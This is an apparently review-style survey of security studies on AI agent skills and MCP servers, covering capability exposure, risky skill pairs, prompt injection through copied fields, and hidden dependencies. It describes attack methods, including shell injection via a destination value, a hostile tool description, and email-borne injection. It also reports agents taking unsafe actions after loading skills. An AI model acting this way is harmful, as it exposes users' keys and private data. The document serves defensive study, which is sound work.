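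The case comes from a cybersecurity test, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would publish malware during ordinary work. It does show that a harmful package published by an agent can run on outside machines. Operators should therefore grant permission to publish separately from permission to install. An agent that only downloads packages doesn't need a key for uploading them, and withholding the key prevents accidental releases. In a test of hacking skills, withholding the key isn't enough, because a capable agent might find another way to publish. The test network should have no route to a public registry.

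## What an installed skill is able to do: a study of 6,309 listings

Withholding a publishing key limits an agent's access, but reviews of skills mostly look at whether the author meant harm. A skill that backs up a laptop reads every file, uses the key to a storage account and sends data to an outside server, and a skill written to steal files needs the same access. An operator therefore also has to ask how much of the agent's existing access each skill would use.

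Pandey and colleagues measured intent and access separately for 6,309 listings, their term for catalog entries for skills. They took 3,947 from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub, and scanned them between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which other people already watch, and those that nobody seemed to use, so the sample represents moderately popular skills in each catalog. One publisher accounts for 266 of the listings.

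### Reading the files and running the skills

A language model first read every file in each listing. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 5,791 listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the other 518. The model looked for signs of hostile intent and, separately, for actions that the instructions and scripts made possible. Ordinary code also searched for passwords written into the files, commands that download a script and run it at once, invisible characters, and program files that a reviewer cannot read as text.

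An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. The researchers recorded the agent's commands, tool calls and network attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from another company, assessed most of the recordings.

| Capability | Listings with evidence in the files | Listings where the sandbox recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% | 518 (8%) |
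| Reading files | 35% | not reported |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (41%) |
| Network access | 31% | 286 (5%) |
| Reading passwords or keys | 13% | 344 (5%) |

Seven listings in ten had at least one capability that Pandey and colleagues class as elevated, while about one in twenty got a malicious or suspicious verdict. They also scored each listing from 0 to 10 for exposure, meaning how far its capabilities reach and how much an agent could amplify them. Of the 1,621 listings that scored 7 or more, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A review that checked only for bad intent would pass all 1,306, often correctly, because a skill that deploys a website, for example, needs a key and a network connection. But the operator should know about that access before installing the skill.

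The researchers counted 62.4% of the least downloaded ClawHub skills in the sample as carrying risk, compared with 69.6% of the most downloaded, probably because people like skills that do more. A skill's popularity is therefore not evidence that its access is limited.

Some of the sandbox figures may reflect the agent's own habits rather than the skills. The agent wrote files with 41% of the skills, but the model that read the files found evidence of writing in only 31%, so some of the writing was probably the agent saving its own results. The shell figure is stranger. The researchers also recorded exactly 518 listings where the agent read environment variables, the settings that a computer passes to programs and that often include keys, and Sonnet read exactly 518 listings. The researchers had the agent do control runs for a smaller group of listings, and in those runs it used the shell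 and read the environment every time. All 518 may therefore come from one group of listings with a different recording setup. If so, the figure measures the agent's behavior, not what the skills do.

To check the verdicts on intent, human reviewers read every file of 140 randomly chosen listings that had been judged benign. They found no missed threats, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. They had not finished reviewing the flagged listings, so the share of flagged skills that are hostile (the precision) is unknown. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict.

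None of this tests the capability shares, which rest on free-text labels that a model wrote and the researchers later sorted into groups. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for telltale code and phrases. They found outgoing network access in 70.5%, more than twice Pandey and colleagues' share. Part of the gap comes from the sample and part from the method, because a phrase search also counts skills that only mention the internet. Three of the five researchers on the larger study also work for Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner and has not released the scan reports. It is reasonable to estimate that about half of the skills can run shell commands, but the second digit of any of these percentages means little.

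### What the allowed-tools field allows

The optional list of tools in a skill's header is a field called allowed-tools. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the example in the standard:

`allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`

Bash is a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The line covers reading files and running commands that start with git, which manages versions of files, or jq, which extracts data from structured files. It lets the agent use these tools without asking. It does not limit the skill to them, although most people would read it that way.

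Suppose the video-summary skill from the lecture example has this line, and the user installs the skill with the line included. When she invokes the skill in Claude Code, the harness stops prompting her to confirm git commands, jq commands and file reading for that turn. The line doesn't prevent the agent from using some other program to upload a file if the skill includes an instruction to do so. The harness applies its usual rule for that program and prompts her if she has prompts turned on. If she has turned them off, the line makes no difference, because there was no prompt to remove. Other harnesses may treat the line differently, since the field is experimental under the standard and support for it may vary.

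Few authors use the field, and nothing compares what they write with the rest of the skill. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 listings, of which 770 named any tools. They compared each list with the capabilities that their model had found in the files:

| How the list compared with the files | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the skill could do | 300 | 39% |
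| Included something the skill did not need | 147 | 19% |
| Both | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

The first and third rows together contain 457 lists, or 59%, that understated what the skill could do. The share was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on SkillsMP. These lists most often omitted shell commands and network access.

The word "understated" is unfair to some authors because it suggests carelessness or dishonesty. An author who lets the agent read files without asking but leaves shell commands for the user to confirm has protected the user, yet the study still counts her list as understated. The 304 lists that included something unnecessary are more worrying for whoever installs the skill, because they remove prompts for no benefit. Given the 59% figure, though, a reviewer can't use the field as an inventory of what a skill can do. Even if every author tried to make the list complete,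 the field has no term for reading passwords or keys, although several proposals would add one.

Android, by contrast, blocks an app from reading the phone's contacts unless the app has requested permission. A developer who forgets to request a permission soon finds out, because her app breaks. Earlier research on phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants accordingly found that developers mostly requested too many permissions. Leaving a tool off a skill's list breaks nothing, so the skill's author has little reason to notice the omission.

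According to Li and colleagues, ChatGPT Plugins was the only widely used extension system for AI models in which an extension could take only the actions it declared. An operator can still restrict a skill by running the agent in a sandbox or blocking its network access. But Li and colleagues point out that neither she nor an auditing tool can tell whether the restrictions match what a skill needs, because the skill doesn't have to declare its needs. She has to find out by trial and error, and each time a skill fails, she is tempted to loosen the restrictions for everything else too.

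### Two harmless skills and one leak

In the lecture example, capability creep came from a single skill, but it can also come from combining two. Suppose an operator installs a skill that summarizes her email and connects her mailbox to it. The skill reads private messages but cannot publish them. A month later she installs a skill that posts to her company's public page, expecting it to publish only what she gives it. Both decisions are sensible, but together they give the agent the ability to publish her private email.

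The agent could leak her private information even if nobody attacks her. She might ask for a post about the week's progress, and the agent might include a detail from a confidential message because it was the most interesting thing that happened that week. An attacker could also email her a prompt injection that tells the agent to post the contents of her inbox. Security researchers use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Her mailbox contains private data and, because anyone can email her, untrusted text. The posting skill added a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues found 628 listings that each combine all three on their own.

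Each approval covered one skill, but the risk came from two skills together. An agent with n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten skills make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. Few operators will think through ten new pairs before installing a simple skill, such as one that reformats spreadsheets.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how many pairs of skills are dangerous. They defined eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations of them, such as reading files together with sending data out. Of their 1,520 ClawHub skills, 869 had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of those, the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

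The phrase search makes that percentage much too high as an estimate of real danger. The researchers had two models mark a sample of 200 flagged cases and a person check every one. After they weighted the results by how common each combination was, only 18.2% of the flagged cases were confirmed as real risks. For the combination closest to the email example, reading files and sending data out, 2 of 20 were confirmed. They estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs carry a real risk. An operator who picked ten of the 651 skills at random could expect about ten flagged pairs, of which about two would carry a real risk. But operators don't pick skills at random, and one who wants help with email and publicity may well choose pairs that carry a real risk.

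Counting pairs of skills can overstate what they add. An agent with a shell can usually read files and reach the internet before anyone installs a skill, so two skills that together provide those capabilities may add nothing. The email example avoids this problem only because the operator connected a mailbox. Pairs matter most when setting up a skill gives the agent a new account or key, or when the harness blocks everything the skills do not need.

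### Whether the agent makes the connection

A dangerous pair of skills does harm only if the agent uses them together. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a particular sequence of skills as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability that harm results if it does. Wang and colleagues' count of pairs is mainly evidence about whether harm is possible, and it doesn't provide a value for a.

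Xie and colleagues built test cases from skills that looked harmless when reviewed alone. One set paired a skill that only found things, such as files, with a skill that acted on whatever it was given. The agent reached a harmful result in up to 33.6% of trials with both skills and almost never with only one. The near-zero result is partly due to the test's design, since one skill can rarely complete a two-step task alone. The 33.6% figure is more informative, because the agent could have declined to connect the steps.

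In a second set of cases, one skill gave a reassuring security assessment, and the agent then decided whether to go ahead with a risky installation. Most of the five models usually went ahead. The paper's summary gives a rate above 96.5% for four of them, while its introduction gives 83.89% for most. An operator who installs a security-checking skill may therefore make her agent less careful if the agent treats the skill's assessment as permission.

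In a third set, the agent approved 15.7% of risky requests without context from another skill and 27.0% with it. The context consisted of remarks, for example that a request appeared to be documented. An employee might also mistake documentation for approval, but she would probably know whose approval she needed.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a supposedly dangerous pair of skills did not make models more willing to download and run a script. They asked six models directly to do this and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 of 18 with the supposedly dangerous pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. Differences between models were much larger. In a separate run of nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence of commands every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued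 the download command but never the command to run the script.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' request named the harmful act, so the models didn't need a skill to suggest it or explain how to do it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the output of one skill gave the agent a target or a reason for the next step. The email leak is more like Xie and colleagues' tests, because the operator never asks for her mail to be published.

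A harness can watch for this connection directly by marking private data when the agent reads it and checking for the mark before anything leaves the machine. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested a monitor of this kind against attacks that included harmful combinations of skills. All of the attacks succeeded without the monitor, and 23% succeeded with it. That is a large improvement, but an operator with a confidential mailbox would still want to approve each post herself.

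### When a safety test was done with fewer tools

A careful operator or a model's developer tests an agent before deployment to see whether it refuses harmful requests and resists prompt injection. The agent may then install skills that the test didn't cover. Badhe and Tiwari note that established benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which measures resistance to prompt injection, mostly test agents with a fixed set of tools.

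A pilot experiment in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) shows how much a good score can depend on which tools the agent has. The prompt injections succeeded in 14.8% of runs in the ordinary setup and in none when a selection step showed the agent only two or three tools per task. They failed because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing, not because the agent had become better at recognizing attacks. This does protect the agent, but the result might not hold if the agent installed one of those tools. The protection also depends on a selection step that an attacker can't manipulate. When the experimenter added a hostile tool whose description said to select it for every task, a language model doing the selecting showed it to the agent in all 39 tasks.

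The most direct evidence comes from *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on harmful requests, once without skills and once with the three most relevant skills from a harmless collection. Only the text of the skills changed, while the tools, permissions and starting conditions stayed the same. In one example, a user asked the agent to microwave a cellphone in a simulated household. The agent refused when it had no skill, but when it was given general instructions for household tasks, it put the phone in the microwave and turned it on, although it had recognized the danger.

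With skills installed, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, from about 43% to 53%. It rose for every model on all three benchmarks. Skills written by experts had a slightly larger effect, so poor writing doesn't explain the increase. The skills also raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points, which is why people install them.

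Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs. Of the 151 requests that the agent handled safely without the skills, 50 led to an unsafe action once it had them, while 11 of the 165 it had handled unsafely became safe. These counts match the results for a single model, Qwen3-30B, so they don't show that a third of safe runs became unsafe across all five models. In 24 of the 50 new failures, the agent took an unsafe step but never completed the harmful request, so a test that recorded only completed harm would have missed them.

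The effect depended largely on whether the skills were relevant to the request. With skills picked at random from the same collection, the unsafe share was 43.4%, almost the same as with no skills. This may help explain why the unrelated skills in Wang and colleagues' test did not make models more compliant. Operators face the higher risk, because a harness loads the skills that fit the request.

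The unsafe-action results come only from harmful requests, so they do not show that skills make an agent dangerous to a user who asks for ordinary things. The experiment also tested only small models: GPT-5.4-nano and four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. A larger model might keep refusing when it is given a procedure, as Sonnet did with the download request. That would need testing, but the 10.3 points should not be used as a forecast for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

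Evidence on stronger models comes mainly from changing the harness. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without additional software around the model. Two of the three arrangements changed the average safety score by less than two points, which suggests that many test results stay about the same when the harness changes. The third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Much of that drop probably came from the test setup, because the copies often did not see the multiple-choice answers. The effect also varied widely between models. On a test of whether models flatter the user, splitting the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

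Gringras tested answers to questions, so his results are weak evidence about an agent that reads mail and posts online. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested something closer to such an agent, using 128 simulated workflows that include adding new capabilities. It compared 14 combinations of model and harness and found that a model could rank well for safety in one harness and poorly in another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. Nobody has shown that installed skills behave like other changes to an agent's surroundings, but if they do, old test results won't necessarily stay valid for longer as models improve.

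None of these experiments followed a leading model as it installed skills over weeks of ordinary work. The existing evidence does show that a safety result is specific to the model, harness and set of skills tested. An operator can't repeat a full evaluation for every new skill, but she can keep a short set of harmful requests relevant to her setting, such as "post this customer's details", and run them whenever the agent gains a new account or a new way to send data out. She should run them with and without the new skill. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) found that agents sometimes act unsafely with no skill installed, so a failure after an installation does not prove that the skill caused it.

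Checking each action helps with combinations of skills that nobody tested. Zhang and colleagues added a guard that examined every proposed tool call before it ran. The guard cut unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark, which is more than the skills had added. The agents still did better on harmless tasks than they had without skills. Because a guard checks the actual post and its destination, it can stop a leak even if the operator never realized that her two skills could be combined.

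## Honest mistakes in skills: a study of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub

An ordinary programming mistake in a skill can also put the user at risk. The mistake often does no harm until an attacker finds a way to send the program hostile input. Agents make that easier because they read web pages, documents and emails, and copy pieces of them into the commands they run.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched every skill on ClawHub for mistakes of this kind, excluding deliberate malware like the ClawHavoc skills. (*Towards Secure Agent Skills* is by a different team, whose lead author is also named Li.) In the attack they study, the user has installed an honest skill, and the attacker controls only something the agent will read, such as an email. The attacker can't change the skill, the catalog, the user's request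 or the model, but can read the skill's published files to look for weak points.

### How outside text becomes a command

The study's running example is a travel skill. Its SKILL.md contains a command with a blank for the destination city. The agent fills in the blank from a source such as an emailed travel request, then passes the completed command to a shell. Certain characters tell the shell to run part of the line as a separate command first and insert the result. If an attacker has written a command inside those characters where the city should be, and the agent copies it unchanged, the shell runs the attacker's command with the user's access.

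This can happen in two places. The agent's own shell may run the attacker's text before starting the skill, in which case the skill's code is not involved. Or the text may reach the skill intact and the skill may mishandle it, for example by passing the city name to a second shell.

Li and colleagues write the command as A(c), where A is the agent and c is the content the attacker controls. A skill counts as exploited if, for some c, running A(c) executes the attacker's payload. They call the first route the agent-shell path and the second the skill-sink path. A sink is an operation that is dangerous when it receives hostile input.

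Skills routinely bring in outside text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which about one in eight referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

### Screening, then reading by hand

The researchers copied the whole catalog in March 2026, when it held skills from 17,130 authors. Of the 48,682 skills, 44.3% contained code and the rest were only text. Automatic tools searched for dependencies with known vulnerabilities, flaws in the author's own code, risky install instructions, and passwords or keys that a skill prints where the agent can read them. The tools were set to miss few problems and therefore raised many false alarms, so a reviewer then read all 3,428 cases flagged by the main detectors.

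The reviewer confirmed 315 of the 848 skills flagged for flawed code, and 22 of the 433 flagged for printing a password or key. Liu and colleagues earlier reported that 26.1% of 31,132 skills have at least one vulnerability, but that figure comes from automatic detection and so may also be too high. It also combines malicious code, careless code and habits that are merely risky, such as leaving a dependency unpinned.

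A second reviewer independently repeated part of the work. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly in most categories but less well on code flaws, where their agreement was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). They differed mainly over whether the agent or the operator sets a particular value, so the figure of 315 depends partly on how a reviewer judges that. That figure also leaves out 32 skills, reported separately, that the researchers confirmed when they searched two file types their first filter had skipped.

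### Known vulnerabilities in dependencies

Most skills on ClawHub declare no dependencies in a file that a tool can check. The researchers scanned the 3,188 that did and could determine exact versions for 3,128. Of these, 49.6% used at least one dependency version with a known vulnerability, meaning a flaw listed in a public database. The affected skills make up only 3.2% of the catalog, so the 49.6% figure does not describe ClawHub as a whole.

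| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| On ClawHub in March 2026 | 48,682 |
| Exact dependency versions could be determined | 3,128 |
| At least one version has a known vulnerability | 1,555 |
| The skill loads the vulnerable package when it runs | 627 |
| Agent input can reach the vulnerable function | 47 |
| The flaw is of a kind that matters most for agents, such as running an attacker's code | 5 |

In 78.3% of the 1,555 skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. However, the scanner fills in a version when an author names only the package, so some of the versions it checked were not chosen by the author. Among skills whose authors had pinned the versions, the share was 57.1%, which is the more reliable figure.

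Li and colleagues contrast this with npm, where 93% of vulnerabilities entered dependency trees before anyone had disclosed them, so only about 7% were already public. The comparable figure for skills is 58.5%, which counts each combination of skill and vulnerability separately. The 78.3% figure isn't comparable because it counts a skill if even one of its vulnerabilities was public at publication. Skill authors could have avoided nearly all of the vulnerabilities that were already public, since a repaired version of the package existed in 98.6% of those cases.

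Five authors' skills contained 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable versions that authors had pinned exactly in Python. These five had used a Python command that lists every package on a computer with its exact version, and published the lists with their skills, whether or not the skills used the packages. One list of 127 lines, which its author copied into 40 skills, accounted for 1,092 of the vulnerable versions.

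Pinning, which would have stopped the harmful postmark-mcp update, also keeps an old flaw in place until somebody changes the pin. Six months later, 88.7% of the vulnerabilities the researchers could recheck were still there, and skill authors had removed or upgraded the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases. More than half of the affected skills had received a new version in the meantime.

### Why an agent can reach so few of them

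A known vulnerability is usually in one function of a package, and a skill that uses the package may never call that function. Three skills in the sandbox tests used an image library with a flaw in a function for evaluating formulas, which none of them needed. Others declared a package but never loaded it. This is why text from an agent can reach the flaw in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%.

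Even among the 47, the danger is often limited. In 15 of them, the flaw could leak a password only if the user's computer had a particular settings file, and in another 13 an attacker could only make the skill crash or hang. The researchers also tested 14 dependency cases in the sandbox and could not exploit any of them. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the result agrees with what the reviewers found by reading the code.

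The 3.0% applies to attacks that arrive through an agent's input. One of the 14 cases had a flaw that would let a remote computer crash a server, which might matter to someone running that skill as a public service. Updating the packages is still sensible, but most users gain little from rushing.

### Flaws in the author's own code

Mistakes in a skill's own scripts were rarer, with 315 confirmed among 48,682 skills, or about 0.6%. But they are easier to reach, because these scripts are built to receive input from the agent. In 289 of them, the script could pass outside text to a shell, and in the other 26 it could run the text as program code.

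One of the latter analyzes e-books. It sends excerpts to a language model, which writes a short program for finding the chapters, and the skill runs whatever program the model returns. If the first attempt causes an error, the skill prompts the model to try again, up to three times. An attacker can hide an instruction in the text of a book so that the model adds harmful code to the program. The skill still works exactly as its author intended, but the harmful code runs with access to the user's keys.

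In 81 of the flagged skills, the instructions in SKILL.md included a step in which the agent passes text from the user or an outside source to the flagged script. An agent that followed those instructions would also pass an attacker's text to the script.

To test whether the flaws could be exploited, the researchers ran 40 cases in a sandbox with fake passwords and harmless payloads. They exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code, and an input check stopped the payload in the other case. In four of the 40 cases, the researchers got past a similar protection by writing input for that particular skill.

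The researchers chose the 22 cases to cover different types of flaw, so 21 of 22 is not an estimate for all 315. The test also began with the hostile text already at the skill's input, so it showed that the flaws were real but not how often an agent would pass an attacker's text to the skill.

### What the live agent did

For that, the researchers built an agent with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and gave it a tool that runs shell commands. They drew 200 skills at random from those flagged for flawed code, including skills the reviewer had later cleared. They placed the payload in an ordinary field, such as a destination, and in some trials added an instruction to copy the field unchanged.

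The agent ran the payload with 97 of the 200 skills, or 48.5%. Unexpectedly, in 95 of those 97 cases, the agent's own shell ran the attacker's text before the skill started, because the agent had copied the text into its command line without the quoting that would have made it harmless.

The researchers confirmed this by repeating the 97 cases, first with the shell and then with a tool that takes the name of a program and a list of values, and passes the values on as plain text. The payload ran in 92 cases with the shell but only 10 with the other tool. In each of those 10 cases, which make up 5.0% of the original 200, it ran through a flaw in the skill.

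| Outcome with the live agent | Skills with a confirmed flaw | Skills cleared by the reviewer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Payload ran, but not through the skill's flaw | 31 | 56 | 87 |
| Text reached the dangerous operation, but a needed package was missing | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| A check in the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Text never got that far | 13 | 54 | 67 |
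| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

More than half of the 97 exploited skills had no flaw of their own. A reviewer could have read all of their code and correctly approved it, and the user would still have been exposed. The 48.5% is therefore a poor measure of the quality of skills on ClawHub and mostly reflects one model and one way of running commands. The 5.0% does depend on the skills, and it is a lower bound because the researchers did not install the missing packages and retry those 18 skills.

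### Whether better models and harnesses would stop it

GPT-4o mini is far behind the models people now use in agents, and newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in outside material.

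None of these figures should replace the 48.5%, because resistance to prompt injection largely means refusing planted instructions, and the attack worked without one for 76 of the 97 exploited skills. The agent only had to copy a value, which is what the user wanted it to do. A better model may detect shell characters in a city name or routinely quote every value. In a smaller pilot with 18 skills, GPT-4o mini cleaned up city names, and all nine attacks that used them failed, but it passed web addresses and dates along unchanged. GPT-4o, which the researchers tried on five skills, refused values that were recognizably code. They expect stronger models to miss malicious values that look ordinary, which seems plausible, but they did not test this on a current model.

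The harness matters at least as much, and the one in the experiment had no safeguards. OpenClaw's default settings come close to that. Its documentation page *Exec tool* describes a tool that runs a line of text as a command in the computer's shell. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the user's own machine run without an approval prompt unless the operator tightens the settings. OpenClaw also leaves sandboxing off by default.

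Claude Code has more safeguards. Anthropic writes that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a shell command it can't fully analyze, even if the user has already allowed part of it, such as anything beginning with git. A command hidden inside a city name might well trigger that prompt. In Auto mode, the usual starting mode in a terminal, a second model, rather than the user, reviews the action. Li and colleagues tested neither safeguard.

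MCP's typed parameters avoid part of the problem, because the agent doesn't have to write a command line, but the server's own code can still mishandle a parameter. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP servers, found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and confirmed each one by getting an agent to trigger it. One was in bytebot, a popular tool that lets agents operate a computer, where a crafted file path could give an attacker full control inside its container. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes using tool descriptions to make agents less likely to trigger such flaws. This could help until a flaw is fixed, but it relies on the model to follow the description every time.

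### Two risks outside the code

The researchers also looked for commands that download a script and immediately run it, and for similar shortcuts in install instructions. Honest skill authors use these for convenience, but the downloaded script can change later. About 910 skills had a risky instruction somewhere in SKILL.md, which the agent reads whenever it uses the skill. About 40 had one in a separate installer file, which a harness doesn't run automatically. A catalog that scanned only installer files would therefore miss most of the risky instructions. The agent still has to decide to run the command, and the study did not measure how often it does.

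A skill can also print a password or key along with its results. The text then enters the model's context, where a later prompt injection could extract it. The 22 confirmed cases are a minimum, and a sample suggests about 125 more among the flagged skills that the reviewer did not read in full. Li and colleagues cite a study of 17,022 skills from another catalog, which ran the skills and confirmed 352 leaks. That rate is much higher, partly because some secrets appear only when a skill is running.

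### Who can fix which flaw

If a catalog alerted skill authors to every vulnerable dependency, it would send about 33 alerts for each vulnerable dependency an agent can reach. Automatic scans for flaws in the author's own code produce fewer than three alerts per confirmed flaw, even before anyone reviews the results. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that catalogs prioritize code flaws and ignore packages a skill never loads. They also recommend checking dependencies at publication, which makes sense because so many of the vulnerabilities are already public by then.

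Catalogs can't yet rely on a language model to review skills' code. When the researchers had a model judge the flagged code one whole function at a time, about a third of the flaws it reported were false alarms, and it missed more than a third of the real ones.

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's existing audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together as a user would expect. This is a good way to catch a weather tool that reads private keys, but an honest travel skill with one careless line would pass this check because it still fits its description. One of the audit's scanners does look for vulnerability patterns in a skill's instructions, but its findings don't decide the verdict.

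Copying makes flaws harder to fix. The researchers found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, and about a fifth of the groups they checked included copies by different authors. If one author fixes a flaw, the others may never hear of it. Six months after the first collection, 83% of the 381 skills with a confirmed risk of any kind were still listed, and together they had 529,181 downloads. Catalogs could group the copies so that one warning reaches all of their authors.

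The most useful repair authors can make is to check values where they enter the skill. A city name needs only letters, spaces and a few punctuation marks, so a script can reject anything else before using it. Authors can also write the skill to start other programs without a shell, and list only the packages it needs.

Harness makers could make the most effective single change by running a skill's documented command through a tool like the one in the researchers' second test. That tool cut the number of working attacks from 92 to 10 without altering any skill. The drawback is that agents use the shell to chain programs together, and some skills depend on that. A harness could keep the shell for commands the model writes itself and use the stricter tool to start skills, but an outside value copied into one of the model's own commands would still be dangerous.

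The remaining 10 need repairs by their authors. Until then, an operator can limit the damage by restricting what the skill can access. The researchers looked further at 264 skills with confirmed code flaws and found that 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code. An attacker who injected one command into such a skill would have access to a secret and a network connection to send it over.

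## Finding out what was installed: hidden dependencies and changing versions

An operator who hears that attackers have taken over a software package needs to know whether her agent uses it. She may not find the package by reading the installed skills, because a skill can bring it in through another skill. The version numbers in her settings may not help either, because the packages an MCP server depends on can change while the server's own version stays the same. Jia and colleagues measured how much skills bring in through other skills, and a lab test by the network-security company Corelight showed how often a server's packages can change.

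### Dependencies written as sentences

Developers of ordinary software usually list the packages it needs in a file that other programs can read. Skills have no standard place for such a list. Only 1.4% of the 1.43 million skills in the study have a dependency field in the header, yet 36.6% depend on a package, another skill or an outside service. Skill developers mention these dependencies in the instructions, scripts or installation commands.

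The researchers built a program called SkillDepAnalyzer to find these dependencies. Suppose the instructions of the video-summary skill from the lecture example include a command that installs a speech-recognition package, a step that uses a skill named "note-cleaner" to tidy the transcript, and a comment that the result resembles the output of another transcription package. The program reads the header for the skill's name and version, then searches the rest of the file for possible dependencies. It accepts the installation command immediately. For the package mentioned in the comment, it checks whether a public registry has a package with exactly that name and whether the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. Here the text doesn't suggest that, so the program keeps the comment as a note and leaves the package out of the dependencies.

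The reference to "note-cleaner" is harder to resolve because 58.73% of the skills in the study share a name with another skill, usually across several repositories. The program searches the user's machine first and then the collected catalog. It ranks the candidates by name, repository, folder path, owner and number of stars (which attackers can buy), in decreasing order of importance. It accepts the top candidate only if its score is high enough.

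After identifying the other skill, the program analyzes it in the same way and adds what it finds. It also looks up each package's own dependencies in the package registries. Skills often refer to one another in circles, so the program keeps a list of the skills it has visited and doesn't analyze any of them twice. Among skills with dependencies, 30.41% lead to at least one such circle, and one suite about storing Bitcoin contains 140 skills that refer to each other. The program produces a SkillBOM, a bill of materials that records the skills, packages and services and how they are connected.

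To test SkillDepAnalyzer, two people marked the dependencies in 500 skills by hand. They disagreed on only 11 of about 1,590. The program found 98% of the dependencies they had marked, and 92% of those it reported were correct. Five ordinary programs for making bills of materials found 39% to 66% of the packages and none of the skills or services, which they aren't designed to record. A language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, found 55% of all dependencies, and more than half of what it reported was wrong.

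The 92% may be too high for the catalog as a whole. The researchers picked the 500 skills to cover every kind of dependency, but nearly two-thirds of the skills in the catalog have none. The full catalog therefore has more examples and passing remarks that the program could mistake for dependencies.

### What the top file leaves out

One of the study's examples fits in three lines:

```
activator-authoring-cli      the skill an operator would review
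└── check-updates            another skill that it uses
    └── GitHub MCP server    a service that check-updates uses
```

An operator can learn from the SKILL.md of activator-authoring-cli that it uses check-updates, but not that the agent may also end up using the GitHub server, which acts with whatever access the user has given it. If check-updates only looks for new versions, as its name suggests, it needs to read very little, but the user's key may also let the agent read and change private code. A SkillBOM would list all three items, so the operator could ask about the server before installing anything.

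A skill can also depend on packages it doesn't name. The skill windows-95-web-designer names three other skills and no packages, but following its references leads to 1,754 packages. This is an extreme case; the median skill in the study has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

Across the catalog, 71.87% of npm exposures and 73.33% of PyPI exposures came through reused skills. An exposure is one skill paired with one package, so a few skills with many packages can dominate both percentages. The skill windows-95-web-designer alone accounts for 1,754 exposures. The share is smaller when counted by skill, as 22.42% of skills with dependencies get packages only through other skills. Reuse can still greatly increase the number of skills that depend on a single package. Skill authors name rimraf, an npm package for deleting files and folders, in 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 skills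 depend on it only through reuse. That is about three and a half times as many, although the paper gives "more than four".

These packages may never reach the operator's computer. The skill format has no standard way to declare a dependency, so a reference to another skill doesn't by itself install that skill. The agent has to follow the reference, or the user has to install a whole collection at once. The study also counts optional dependencies. A SkillBOM made from published files therefore lists what could be installed, and the operator still needs a record of what was actually installed.

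Jia and colleagues then searched the dependency trees for items with publicly reported problems and for suspicious commands:

| What the skill leads to | Skills affected | Only through a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| axios, an npm package that attackers once compromised | 3,413 | 3,345 (98.01%) |
| An MCP server with a publicly reported problem | 29 | 27 (93.10%) |
| A command that appears to download and run code | 6,097 | 3,888 (63.77%) |
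| A skill publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13.40%) |

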